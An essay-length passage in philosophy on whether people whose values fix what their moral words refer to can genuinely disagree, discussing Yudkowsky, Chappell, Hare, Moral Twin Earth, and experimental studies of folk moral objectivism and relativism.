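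Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. Further along, the lines split, with the Red Line going to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. In the same way, moral theories designed to fit the same familiar cases can give very different answers about unfamiliar ones. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. They agree about a great deal of practical ethics, but taken to the extreme, classical utilitarianism implies that the best universe is full of bliss, while negative utilitarianism implies that it is empty.

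Carlsmith also doubts that anything would bring people's values back together once they diverged. A false belief about the world leads to failed predictions, which give the believer a reason to correct it. Yudkowsky argues that values aren't corrected in this way, so an AI reflecting on its values could settle on any of many coherent results. Carlsmith asks why the same isn't true of humans, who also start with different values and have conflicting motives.

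Whether small differences grow depends on which arguments persuade which people. Suppose two medical students with the standards 2.01w + 2h and 2w + 2.01h hear the earlier arguments from comfort and from trust. Since each argument persuades only people who already give the value it favours at least equal weight, the first student will end up with V_A and the second with V_B, regardless of the order in which they hear the arguments. Suppose instead that each argument persuades only people who have been neglecting the value it favours, and leads them to weigh the two values equally. Then the argument from comfort would move Ben to 2w + 2h, and the argument from trust would move Ana there too. Real arguments probably do some of both, and the cross-cultural studies don't measure which effect is stronger.

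A small difference in values can still lead people to recommend very different plans. Suppose Ana's standard is 1.01w + h and Ben's is w + 1.01h, where w is welfare and h is honesty. Each has 100 units of effort, and each unit produces one unit of either. Ana would put all her effort into welfare, and Ben would put all his into honesty. They would agree on whether almost any act was right, but choose opposite plans as the best. Yet Ana would score her own plan at 101 and Ben's at 100, so by her standard little would be lost if they followed his.

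Her loss would be much greater if she thought welfare and honesty were worthless without each other. If her standard were w × h, an even division would score 50 × 50 = 2,500, and Ben's plan would score zero. In Yudkowsky's example of boredom, too, one missing value ruins everything else. Carlsmith says more work is needed on when slightly different values lead to very different outcomes, and he thinks a great many people would produce far better futures than an agent that wanted only paperclips.

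Readers of Carlsmith's essay suggested another reason why human differences might do less damage, which is that people often care about others getting what they want. One commenter argued that this concern connects even people whose values differ most, but wasn't sure that an individual's concern for others would survive reflection. In the earlier calculation with V_A and V_B, such concern gives Ana and Ben the same standard only if each counts the other's original values as much as their own. Weaker concern may still keep Ana from imposing a future that Ben would hate.

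People can even agree on a plan without caring about each other. Another commenter imagined a world in which everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. They could all support building an AI that feeds everyone. But if each person's "right" referred to whatever got that person fed, they would be calling the same plan right by different standards, and they would stop agreeing once there was too little food for everyone.

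## Whether people with different values can disagree

If Ana's values fix what her "right" refers to and Ben's fix what his does, both can speak truly when she calls the doctor's lie right and he denies it. They would then be talking past each other, using one word for two things. Many philosophers consider this a reason to reject speaker-fixed reference, because people with different values clearly do disagree. Chappell made the objection with Bob, who says that abortion is wrong, and Sally, who says that it isn't. In full, the argument is:

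1. Bob's "wrong" refers to what Bob's values condemn, and Sally's "wrong" refers to what Sally's values condemn.
2. So if Bob's values condemn abortion and Sally's don't, Bob speaks truly when he says "abortion is wrong", and Sally speaks truly when she says "abortion is not wrong".
3. Two people disagree only if what they say can't both be true.
4. Bob and Sally disagree about abortion, even if their values differ in this way.
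5. So the first premise is false.

Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was analysing something other than morality. If moral words refer to each speaker's own values, Bob's and Sally's moral statements are compatible. A defender of that view therefore has to deny either that disagreement requires incompatible statements or that Bob and Sally disagree.

### Bob, Sally and the paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky accepts that disagreement requires incompatible statements. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he holds that two people can disagree only if they could also agree and if one of them could be in error. To agree, they must be talking about the same thing, and to be in error, one of them must have a false belief about it.

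He thinks they usually do hold between human beings, and in his dialogue Bob and Sally explain why. Bob believes it should be possible to persuade most people that abortion is wrong. Sally believes most people would agree with her instead if they knew the facts she knows and had heard the same moral arguments. So each assumes that they share a standard, and they conclude that at least one of them is mistaken about what it implies. If they do share a standard, the objection doesn't arise, because they have different opinions about abortion but the same underlying values.

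If no argument could ever lead two people to agree about what is right, however, they don't mean the same thing by "right". They would both be mistaken in believing that they disagreed.

Yudkowsky describes two machines, one that makes as many paperclips as it can and one that makes as many pencils as it can. Suppose they want the same factory. They could agree exactly on how many paperclips or pencils it would produce and still fight over it. Yudkowsky says that they aren't disagreeing about anything and are just different optimisation processes. He argues that they don't even disagree about which goal should direct their actions, because "should" needs some criterion before it refers to anything, and the machines have no criterion in common.

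He considers this an extreme thing to say about another human being and recommends against saying it. But if Ana's and Ben's corrected values really are V_A and V_B, his account implies that they are in the machines' position when they discuss the white lie, and only think they disagree. If reflection would instead lead both of them to the same standard, their dispute is about whether that standard favours the lie.

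Chappell takes it as given that people with fundamentally different values can disagree. Yudkowsky replies that they only seem to, and he can explain the appearance by people's ignorance of their own standards. This explanation works for Bob and Sally, who can't see everything their values imply. But Chappell thinks that even people who knew everything their values implied could disagree. Ana and Ben are close to that position once they have accepted the scores that V_A and V_B give the lie. They would probably keep arguing about the lie, whereas a British speaker and an American would stop arguing about rubbers once they discovered that they use "rubber" differently.

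One reader asked Chappell how a disagreement that nothing could resolve differs from two people talking past each other. He thinks that both people are trying to meet a standard outside themselves, and that they can disagree about whether an act meets it even if nothing does, as error theorists hold.

### The missionary and the cannibals

The British philosopher R. M. Hare had described a more extreme case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" to commend people and their actions. He applies it to gentle people, and they apply it to fierce people who take many scalps. The cannibals understand that he is commending gentle people and are surprised only by his choice. The example relies on an ugly stereotype, as Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), but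 the argument doesn't depend on the stereotype.

Hare considers a theory on which "good" partly means "doing no murder" when a missionary uses it and "producing the most scalps" when cannibals do. On this theory, if the missionary said that taking scalps isn't good and the cannibals said that it is, they wouldn't contradict each other. Hare thinks that they obviously would, and that the word must therefore mean the same thing for both. Since they apply it to such different people, he concludes that its meaning depends on the attitude that speakers use it to express, which makes him an expressivist.

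The disagreement between the missionary and the cannibals is harder for Yudkowsky to explain than the argument between Bob and Sally. We can think that the missionary and the cannibals disagree without believing that reflection would lead them to agree.

However, two people can both use a word to commend without referring to the same thing. "Delicious" commends food, but if one person calls oysters delicious and another says they aren't, many of us would say that each is right about their own taste. So Hare can't rely on commendation alone. He also needs the judgement that the missionary and the cannibals contradict each other in a way that the two diners don't.

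### Boyd's theory and Moral Twin Earth

The best-known version of the objection concerns a theory the philosopher Richard Boyd published in 1988. Boyd is a moral realist who thinks that goodness is a natural property, one that belongs to the world science investigates. He doesn't claim that anyone could discover this by reflecting on the word "good", just as nobody discovered that water is H₂O by reflecting on the word "water".

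*From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) quotes Boyd's theory that a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For example, people can recognise clear samples of water, teach each other true things about it and defer to experts in difficult cases, so what they say using "water" becomes more accurate about H₂O. In the theory's terms, H₂O regulates their use of the word. Boyd suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including friendship, health and control over one's own life.

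If one property regulates everybody's use of "good", people with very different opinions about goodness can still disagree about the same thing. Scientists with rival theories of the electron can do so too, because electrons regulate how they all use the word "electron".

Horgan and Timmons tested this theory in papers from 1991 and 1992, using a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth story. In the original, Twin Earth is a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is XYZ instead of H₂O. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. If a visitor had said "water is H₂O" and a local had said "no, it isn't", both would have been right, and they would have nothing left to argue about.

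Moral Twin Earth is also just like Earth, and its inhabitants use the words "right" and "good" much as we do. They judge actions and institutions with them, generally act on these judgements, and consider them especially important. But different properties regulate the words on the two planets. We suppose that the property on Earth is consequentialist, depending on how good an act's outcome is, and that the one on Moral Twin Earth is deontological, depending on whether the act respects certain duties. *Moral Twin Earth* (Chappell 2011) gives a short version in which the two properties are maximising happiness and conforming to Kant's categorical imperative.

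Suppose the doctor's lie has the best outcome but violates a duty of honesty. A visitor from Earth says it was right, and a local says it wasn't. If Boyd's theory is correct, this should strike us like the conversation about water, and learning what regulates each word should end the argument. Horgan and Timmons think we naturally describe the case differently, saying that the visitor and the local mean the same thing by "right" but have different moral beliefs. They conclude that moral words don't get their referents in the way Boyd describes.

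Whether we judge that the two planets disagree depends on how similar their practices are. If people on the other planet called an act "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, and said that right acts build muscle, we would think they were talking about fitness. David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the original story is underdescribed and loses force when someone fills in the details. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the story. For Boyd, a property regulates a word only if people's beliefs tend to become truer of that property, so we can't simply stipulate that any two similar communities have different properties regulating their words.

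### From two planets to two people

The argument against speaker-fixed reference has the same form. Boyd's theory makes the referent of "right" depend on what regulates a community's use of the word, and speaker-fixed reference makes it depend on what a speaker values. If Ana and Ben have different values, they therefore use "right" to refer to different things, as the communities on the two planets do, unless something other than their values gives the word the same referent for both of them. The objection is more pressing here, because Boyd can at least say that people on Earth disagree with each other.

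Horgan and Timmons think that differences of the kind they imagine probably exist among human beings. Their example is a dispute between Putnam and Robert Nozick, who thought that governments may not spend money on welfare. Putnam reports that Nozick objected even to public schools. Without them, some poor families would let their children grow up illiterate, but Nozick thought private charity should deal with that. Putnam found an absolute right to property counterintuitive and thought it lacked good arguments. Both men had thought hard about their views and knew the relevant facts, and Horgan and Timmons consider it desperate to insist that more reflection would have brought them to agree. If it wouldn't have, speaker-fixed reference implies that, in a serious dispute about political philosophy, the two men were talking past each other.

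Yudkowsky could reply that nobody knows where ideal reflection would have led Putnam and Nozick. But Horgan and Timmons have another case, in which ideal reflection would lead every human to the same consequentialist theory and every Martian to the same deontological one. Horgan and Timmons think that if humans and Martians met, learned each other's languages and lived together, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Agreement among humans would give Ana and Ben a common referent, but it wouldn't explain how humans could disagree with Martians.

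Horgan and Timmons call a theory of a word's meaning chauvinistic if it ties the meaning so closely to one person's or group's use that genuine disagreements no longer count as disagreements. They also accuse Boyd of ending up with the relativism he wanted to avoid. Relativism is less of a problem for a defender of speaker-fixed reference, who may be happy to accept some form of it but still has to explain why Ana and Ben seem to disagree.

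### Disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. If one friend wants to stay in for the evening and another wants them both to go out, they disagree in attitude, even if they have the same beliefs about the two plans. So two people can disagree even when neither says anything false.

Stevenson thought that moral words have an emotive meaning as well as a descriptive one, but his distinction is useful without that theory. Ana's "right" could refer to V_A, and she could still use it to show that she favours the lie, while Ben shows that he opposes it. Their dispute would then be about whether doctors are to tell such lies, since they can't both get what they want from the next doctor. This explains why accepting all the scores in the table doesn't end the argument, and why people with different values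 argue about morality at all, since each wants to change what the other wants.

But opposed wants are much more common than moral disagreement. The paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser want incompatible things, and so do the two mothers who each need the only dose of medicine for her own child. Neither mother has to think the other is making a mistake, and each might admit that she would do the same in the other's place. Ana does think Ben is making a mistake. Chappell granted that Yudkowsky's theory could allow for people with opposed wants, but objected that it doesn't allow for opposed moral judgements.

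Stevenson's distinction also doesn't explain why Ben can reply, "That's false," although it can explain why he and Ana keep arguing. They argue as if only one of them could be speaking truly, but if Ana's "right" refers to V_A, what she said is true, however much Ben dislikes the lie. If someone on the phone said, "It's raining here," nobody would reply, "That's false," because it was dry at their own end.

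### Negotiating the use of a word

Suppose a hospital isolates every patient with a fever. A doctor and a nurse both know that a patient's temperature is 37.9 degrees, but the doctor says he has a fever and the nurse says he doesn't. Each may be right by their own standard for "fever", but they still disagree about which temperatures should count as a fever, and that determines whether the hospital isolates him.

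Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker promotes their own way of using a word by using it that way, often without realising that the dispute is about the word. They acknowledge that Stevenson had a similar idea in 1938, when he argued that people in many seemingly ordinary disputes are pressing each other to change the descriptive criteria for an emotionally charged word. Plunkett and Sundell claim that such negotiations are common enough that we can't infer from a disagreement alone that the speakers mean the same thing, though they don't claim that every moral dispute is a negotiation of this kind.

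On this view, Ana and Ben are arguing about how people should use "right". This needn't be a trivial question, because people praise, blame and instruct each other with the word. Suppose that a hospital tells its doctors to do whatever is right, and that they will follow whichever use of the word becomes standard. A doctor at a patient's bedside has to choose between the white lie and the painful truth:

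| Standard use of "right" | What the doctor does | Score by V_A | Score by V_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | tells the white lie | 5 | −1 |
| Ben's | tells the painful truth | −2 | 2 |

Ana has a good reason to want her own use to prevail, because the outcome would be 7 points better by her values. Ben would gain 3 points by his values if his use prevailed. So they could know all the scores and still have something important to argue about.

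Ana and Ben are each making a claim about how people should use the word "right", but "should" seems as likely as "right" to depend on the speaker's values. Given the values in the table, "People should use 'right' in Ana's way" would then be true when Ana says it, because 5 is greater than −2, and false when Ben says it, because −1 is less than 2. They would be talking past each other again, this time about language. A defender of this explanation could say that Ana's and Ben's attitudes to the two uses conflict, but then the explanation depends on disagreement in attitude after all.

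Ana and Ben would probably also deny that they are discussing a word. If the hospital replaced "right" with two new words, one for each standard, they would still argue about what the doctor should have told the patient. In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some disputes about value are negotiations over words, but argues that the theory reverses the direction of justification by basing negotiations over a word's best use on its existing social role. Ben presumably objects to the lie first, and objects to people calling it right because he thinks the doctor shouldn't have told it.

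### Judgements about a foreign language

One can also resist the objection by denying that our judgements about these cases are good evidence. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people judge as Horgan and Timmons expect, but points out that these are English speakers' judgements about a language they don't speak. Linguists rely on how people use their own language and on which uses competent speakers find acceptable, not on whether English speakers think an English word can express disagreement with a sentence in an imaginary language.

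She also thinks that saying the other planet uses the word "right" prejudges the question. Linguists usually distinguish words by their meanings, so "bank" meaning a financial institution and "bank" meaning a riverside are two words. If the people on Moral Twin Earth use our word "right", it has our meaning, and we don't need to ask anyone's opinion. To be fair to Horgan and Timmons, she restates the case with a new word, "R", which plays much the same role on Moral Twin Earth as "right" does on Earth.

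Dowell questions whether English speakers can tell if "R" means "right". She compares theories of meaning to theories in biology, which we don't test by asking people what they would count as a biological process in an imaginary case. Speakers' judgements about "R" would be good evidence if understanding "right" required implicit knowledge of what determines its referent in every possible environment, but she argues that this requirement is far too demanding to fit what we know about how people learn languages.

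One response is that most philosophers trust people's judgements about "water" on Putnam's Twin Earth. Dowell replies that this only links the two cases, and that we would still need a reason to trust the judgements about "water". Accepting this reply could weaken the position of anyone who used the water example to argue that values fix the referent of "right", since they would be giving up some of their own evidence. Expressivists could also lose support, because they often cite their ability to explain these judgements as an advantage of their theory.

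Her argument helps the indexical theory less than it helps the view that values fix what "right" refers to without being part of its meaning. The indexical theory expects competent speakers to understand how "right" works, so their conviction that Ana and Ben contradict each other is evidence against the theory. On the other view, people might be no more reliable at judging whether two speakers mean the same thing than a medieval farmer was at judging whether two liquids were both water.

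But Ana and Ben, unlike the people on Moral Twin Earth, both speak English. English speakers who judge that Ana and Ben contradict each other are judging an exchange in their own language, which is much closer to the evidence that linguists normally use. A defender could say that Ana and Ben speak slightly different languages, as Chappell said of his imaginary self with a serial killer's desires. But then any two people with different values would speak different languages, and hardly anyone would be a competent judge of moral English. Ignoring everyone's judgements about disagreement would remove one reason for thinking that Ana and Ben refer to the same thing, but it wouldn't tell us what they are arguing about.

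### Disagreement about reasons

In a 2024 reply, *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow defend a theory on which a moral word refers to whatever best fits the role that people's shared moral beliefs give it. Two communities with different moral beliefs could therefore refer to different things by "obligatory". Elliott and Isserow argue that the communities could still disagree, and they look for the conflict in beliefs that aren't about words.

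In one example, two characters, Kano and Sonya, are talking about when their match will start. Kano has said that it will start when it next rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says that the match will start soon, and Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both remarks could be true, for instance if there are other clouds in the west that neither has noticed. But Sonya is clearly disagreeing with Kano, because she expects the wind to blow the storm away from them. So the premise that people disagree only if their statements can't both be true is false as it stands.

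People can also disagree while meaning different things by the same words, as long as some of their beliefs conflict. Suppose Kano says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya later learns that "conscious" means "able to speak" in his language. She had misunderstood him, but they still disagree about torturing beings that are both conscious and able to speak. If she had learned instead that his word "torture" meant "play with", they would have had nothing to disagree about.

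Elliott and Isserow apply this to a case in which Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory and Kano, who comes from another world, says it isn't. They assume that the two use "obligatory" for different properties and that both speak truly. But Sonya is likely to believe that people usually have especially weighty reasons to give to charity, apart from any benefit to themselves. Kano, who also links his own word to such reasons, is likely to deny this, and at most one of them can be right about the reasons.

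Ana and Ben could similarly be arguing about whether the doctor had most reason to tell the lie. This sounds much more like what people have in mind when they argue about right and wrong than a negotiation over words does. It also explains why each thinks the other has made a mistake, which disagreement in attitude does not.

However, it works only if "reason" refers to the same thing for both of them. If a speaker's values fix what "right" refers to, it would be odd if they didn't also affect what "reason" refers to. Ana's "most reason" may refer to what V_A favours most and Ben's to what V_B favours most, in which case both could again be right. Elliott and Isserow anticipate a version of this problem. They answer that if two communities' words for reasons and obligations play similar roles but apply to different acts, the communities are also likely to have conflicting beliefs about matters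 that don't involve such words. For example, moral beliefs often include assumptions about what motivates people and how a virtuous person will behave.

That is plausible for two whole communities, but Ana and Ben agree about all the facts concerning the doctor and the patient. They could still disagree about what most people would think after hearing all the arguments, which is roughly what Bob and Sally disagree about. But even if they agreed about that too, and both expected people to remain divided about white lies forever, Ana could still think that Ben is wrong.

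Elliott and Isserow concede that if "obligatory" were just a label for a list of acts, disputes about it would be about labels. A defender of speaker-fixed reference can reply that "right" is more than a label, because Ana uses it to decide what to do. But Ben also uses his word to decide what to do, and he and Ana reach different decisions.

### Deciding what to do

That difference remains even if neither of them has any false beliefs. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to recent work by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is right in both Earth's sense and the local sense. The visitor still has to decide which kind of knowledge to consult before acting. For someone on Earth, having only the Twin Earth kind would be about as bad in practice as having false moral beliefs, because it would lead to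 the wrong acts.

A hypothetical nurse has studied under both Ana and Ben and knows how each would score every act. A dying patient asks her whether he will recover. She knows that a comforting lie is right by V_A but not by V_B, and she still has to answer him. If she asks her teachers for advice, Ana will tell her to lie and Ben will tell her not to. She can't follow both, and it would be strange to say that their advice doesn't conflict.

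On this account, Ana and Ben disagree about what to do. But if the nurse's question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on whose values are used, all three are talking about one standard. "What to do" would then have a shared referent, which "right" lacks if each speaker's values fix what it refers to. If her question has no such answer, Ana and Ben are each telling her what they want her to do, and they disagree only in attitude.

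In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli proposes combining realism about moral judgements with expressivism about the last "ought" before someone acts. People on both planets could then be right about the properties their moral words refer to and still be in conflict, because each would use the last "ought" to express an attitude about what to do. A defender of speaker-fixed reference could similarly say that Ana's "right" refers to V_A, while her last "ought" expresses her support for the lie.

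The proposal requires "right" and the last "ought" to differ, but for many speakers they may not. When Ana said the lie was right, she may already have been giving her final answer about what the doctor ought to do. If so, Ben rejected that answer, and he could do so while agreeing with everything she might say about V_A.

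## What experiments show about ordinary moral talk

Hare, Chappell, and Horgan and Timmons all rely on claims about how people would describe certain moral disagreements. Philosophers have mostly consulted only their own judgement about this. Over the past two decades, researchers have also asked students, children and paid online participants. They usually describe two people who make opposite moral claims and ask whether at least one must be wrong.

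### Bank robbery and abortion

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and marked it as true, false or an opinion. For each student, the researchers then chose five statements the student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and said that someone else had disagreed. They asked the student whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was mistaken.

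A response scored 3 if the student both called the statement true or false and thought the other person was mistaken, 2 if the student did only one of these, and 1 if the student did neither. The average score was 2.91 for factual statements, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. Half of the 100 responses about ethics scored 3.

However, the students treated some ethical statements very differently from others. Sixty-one percent marked it as true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad, but only 36% marked it as true that giving anonymously to charity is good, although the students agreed with both statements almost equally strongly. Two percent marked it as true that abortion is permissible, and 92% called this a matter of opinion.

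In a second experiment, Goodwin and Darley asked 76 people whether there can be a correct answer about each statement's truth. Eighty-three percent said yes about the bank robbery and 17% about assisted death. Only nine people gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements. When participants learned that someone disagreed with them, 70% of their responses about ethics got the top score for objectivity, but these again concerned statements they felt strongly about, so the figure probably overstates how objective they considered ethics in general.

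If speaker-fixed reference is correct, we might expect people to call their own moral claim true and still allow that someone who rejects it isn't mistaken. Only 11 of 100 responses in the first experiment and 12 of 152 in the second fit this pattern. But the people who disagreed were described as earlier participants in the same research, so the students may have assumed that those people shared their standard.

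### Classmates, warriors and aliens

In 2011, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues tested whether such an assumption explained the earlier results in *Folk Moral Relativism*. They compared morality with the seasons. Someone in New York would normally say anyone who denies that January is a winter month is wrong, until she remembers that the other person might be in Australia.

In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York considered two acts: a man killing his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and someone stabbing a passer-by to test a new knife. The students were told that a classmate thought the act was wrong and that someone else thought it was permissible. For some students, this other person was an ordinary student at their college. For others, he belonged to the Mamilons, an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon, or to the Pentars, imaginary aliens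 who care nothing for love or friendship and mainly want the universe to contain more equilateral pentagons.

The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The averages were 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. A study of 151 students in Singapore found the same pattern but a smaller effect. In another study, 61 students considered all three cases together and still answered them differently, so they apparently didn't regard the difference as a mistake.

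These averages hide a lot of disagreement. The answers about the Mamilon had a standard deviation of 2.05, slightly more than the 2 that an even spread over all seven points would give. An average near the middle of the scale therefore doesn't mean that most students were neutral.

Sarkissian and colleagues also checked several other explanations. Changing the person who committed the act from American to Algerian had no overall effect, but changing the person who judged it did. The students also weren't relativists about everything. In a study of 88 students at Duke University, some read about a Mamilon who thought that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter or that pasta grows on trees. They mostly agreed that someone must be wrong, with an average of 5.5, while those who read about moral cases averaged 3.3. In a final study, students were less willing to call a belief incorrect in the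 moral cases than in the factual ones, but more willing to say that someone lacked a good reason for it. So their tolerant answers about truth don't simply reflect a belief that both people had reasonable grounds for their views.

### Disagreement without a mistake

A later paper, Khoo and Knobe's *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, used the same characters to test the premise that people disagree only if their claims can't both be true. In the story, Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim interrupts to say that Dylan did something wrong. Some participants rated whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. Others rated whether Jim could appropriately reject Sam's claim by saying "No" or, in a second experiment, whether Sam and Jim disagree.

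The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from Sarkissian and colleagues' first study and Khoo and Knobe's second experiment, which had 521 online participants.

| Who thinks the act is permissible | Sarkissian and colleagues: one must be wrong | Khoo and Knobe: one must be incorrect | Khoo and Knobe: they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the same culture | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
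| A member of the Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An alien | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

People became less sure that someone must be incorrect as the speakers became less alike, but they remained confident that the speakers disagreed. The first experiment, with 248 participants, found a similar gap. Participants' ratings were 3.8 for whether the alien or Jim must be incorrect and 5.4 for whether Jim could say "No". A third experiment, with 299 participants, found no significant gap when the alien claimed that Napoleon went into battle in a helicopter.

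Khoo and Knobe explain this by treating an assertion as a proposal to change what people in a conversation take for granted. If one person says "Let's get a coffee" and another says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, although neither has said anything true or false. Similarly, two people's moral claims could be incompatible proposals even if neither claim is false. According to Finlay (2017), relativists now use evidence of this kind to argue that the burden of explanation falls on their opponents.

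The evidence weakens the premise, but it doesn't show that most people think both speakers are right. Even for the alien, the average of 4.2 was slightly above the midpoint. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the experiments can't show how many people would say both that two speakers disagree and that neither has to be incorrect.

### Whether the aliens understand stabbing

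A participant might think that the Pentar doesn't know what a knife does to a person. In that case, the alien isn't approving of the same act that the classmate condemns. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, changed the design of the experiment and varied whether the alien could understand the harmful action. With these changes, participants gave objectivist answers at high rates. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, consider this a convincing challenge to the results of Sarkissian and colleagues.

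It also affects Khoo and Knobe's results about aliens, but not the smaller gap they found for speakers from the same culture. If people excuse the alien because they think it has misunderstood the act, their answers are not evidence about speakers like Ana and Ben, who agree on all the facts about the doctor's lie but have different values.

The Pentar stories resemble Moral Twin Earth but don't test it directly. Participants learned what the aliens want, but not whether the aliens use moral words much as we do.

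Experiments on the original Twin Earth story suggest that we can't safely assume what people would say about it. Tobia and co-authors (2017) found that people use two sets of criteria to classify things such as water, whereas philosophers usually expect them to use only deep causal properties. Horgan and Timmons's argument depends on a contrast between "right" and "water", which is less clear if ordinary speakers are divided about whether XYZ is water.

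### What participants think the question means

In *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), Lance Bush and David Moss doubt that most participants in this research are answering a metaethical question. They point out that students often confuse the relevant positions after weeks of teaching, while survey participants usually get a paragraph of explanation or less. Participants could also nearly always mistake the survey question for a more familiar one.

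Goodwin and Darley told one participant that another person had disagreed with him about whether it was wrong to fire into a crowd. He suggested that the other person might have been thinking of protecting people from a threat, instead of attributing the disagreement to different values. Goodwin and Darley had asked participants to explain such disagreements so that they could exclude misreadings, and they excluded 7 of 102 responses. Bush and Moss recoded 100 of the explanations. They judged that 41% attributed the disagreement to different moral attitudes, as Goodwin and Darley had intended, 44% attributed it to something else, and 15% were unclear.

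The researchers did their own coding, and someone can misidentify the source of a disagreement and still understand what "mistaken" means. But the errors could distort the results in either direction. A participant who imagines two different situations will tend to say that neither person is mistaken, even if she is a realist. Another may say "surely mistaken" only to condemn shooting into crowds. We can't correct for both errors without knowing how common each is.

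Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to solve the problem by first teaching people how claims about what is wrong differ from claims about the nature of morality. They surveyed 172 online workers and students, tested their understanding, and excluded those who did badly or rushed. The remaining 117 took an average of 45 minutes. Participants chose between theories, metaphors and comparisons for morality in general, and interpreted disagreements about ten specific statements.

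The disagreement task addressed a flaw in earlier studies. When two people from the same culture disagree, a cultural relativist should say, as a realist would, that one of them is wrong, because she thinks their culture's standard applies to both. Pölzler and Wright therefore gave participants who said that one person was wrong another case, in which the speakers came from different cultures and each claim matched the dominant view in the speaker's own culture.

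In this study, 77% of the answers about morality in general and 89% of the answers about specific statements were anti-realist, meaning they denied that moral claims are true independently of what people think. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist, and none was consistently realist. The most common answers made truth depend on an individual's beliefs (25% of the general answers and 42% of the specific ones) or on a culture's beliefs (36% and 24%). When Pölzler and Wright counted as a realist everyone who thought that one of two disagreeing people from the same culture was wrong, the realist share for specific statements rose from 11% to 40%. This suggests that earlier studies had counted many cultural relativists as realists.

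The figures still depend on the answers participants were offered. Three of the four initial answers in the disagreement task were anti-realist, so random choices would have been anti-realist at least three-quarters of the time. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge the imbalance, but report that the same task produced mostly realist answers about scientific statements. The list also contained nothing as extreme as murder, and selecting careful participants may have favoured a particular kind of person.

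Better understanding doesn't seem to turn people into realists. *Moral progress, knowledge and error* tested, less directly, whether people believe in objective moral progress, knowledge and error. Most answers didn't support this belief, either in an ordinary sample or in one made up of philosophers and philosophy students. But Pölzler and Wright allow that untrained people may have no settled view about moral objectivity, and may form one only while someone explains the options. If so, their study shows what participants came to think during those 45 minutes, which may differ from what they had assumed whenever they called something wrong.

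Moss and colleagues suggest that people also use their answers to signal how tolerant they are. In their studies, participants considered relativists more tolerant and empathic, and objectivists more serious about morality. When participants had to try to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, they changed their answers accordingly. But just telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is unclear how much signalling influences ordinary answers.

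### Which accounts of reference the answers support

Speaker-fixed reference correctly predicts that who makes a moral claim can matter more than who acted. It also predicts that two classmates can both be right if their corrected values differ, but participants tended to reject this. They may have assumed that the classmates shared a standard. A better test would stipulate that both speakers know all the facts and that no argument would change either one's mind, as we did with Ana and Ben.

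Pölzler and Wright's results are not clearly stronger support, although many of their participants made truth depend on the individual. The relevant option in their list of theories was that an act is wrong only if you believe it is, which is closer to simple subjectivism. Yudkowsky would reject that option because he thinks murder would still be wrong if he took a pill and came to approve of it. He would have to choose the realist option, on which a wrong act would still be wrong if you or most of your culture thought otherwise. So even someone who understood every question perfectly could hold that values fix the referent of "wrong" and count as a realist.

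Khoo and Knobe's experiments create a different problem for Yudkowsky, who says that two machines with incompatible goals don't disagree about anything. Participants were confident that Jim and the alien disagreed, but less sure that either was incorrect. That second result helps the view that each speaker fixes what their own moral words refer to, but speakers can still disagree in attitude.

The indexical theory is more vulnerable to these results because it implies that competent speakers understand how moral words work. *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* contrasts "2,377 is prime" with "I am an epistemologist". Hardly anyone would think that two people contradict each other if one says "I am an epistemologist" and the other says "I am not". But when one person calls an act wrong and another denies it, people are divided over whether the two contradict each other, and their answers vary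 with the case. At best, "wrong" works like "winter", which is relative in a way that people can overlook for years.

These results need not matter much to a realist like Boyd, because people can refer to a property without knowing what fixes the reference. But realists often argue that we should presume morality to be objective because ordinary people experience it that way, and Pölzler and Wright's results weaken that argument. The philosopher David Brink had already written that his appeal to common sense was "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". He was appealing to what moral practice presupposes, which people may not be able to report. Error theorists need a similar reply, because they think that moral words are meant to refer to an independent standard, and many participants deny that they intend this.

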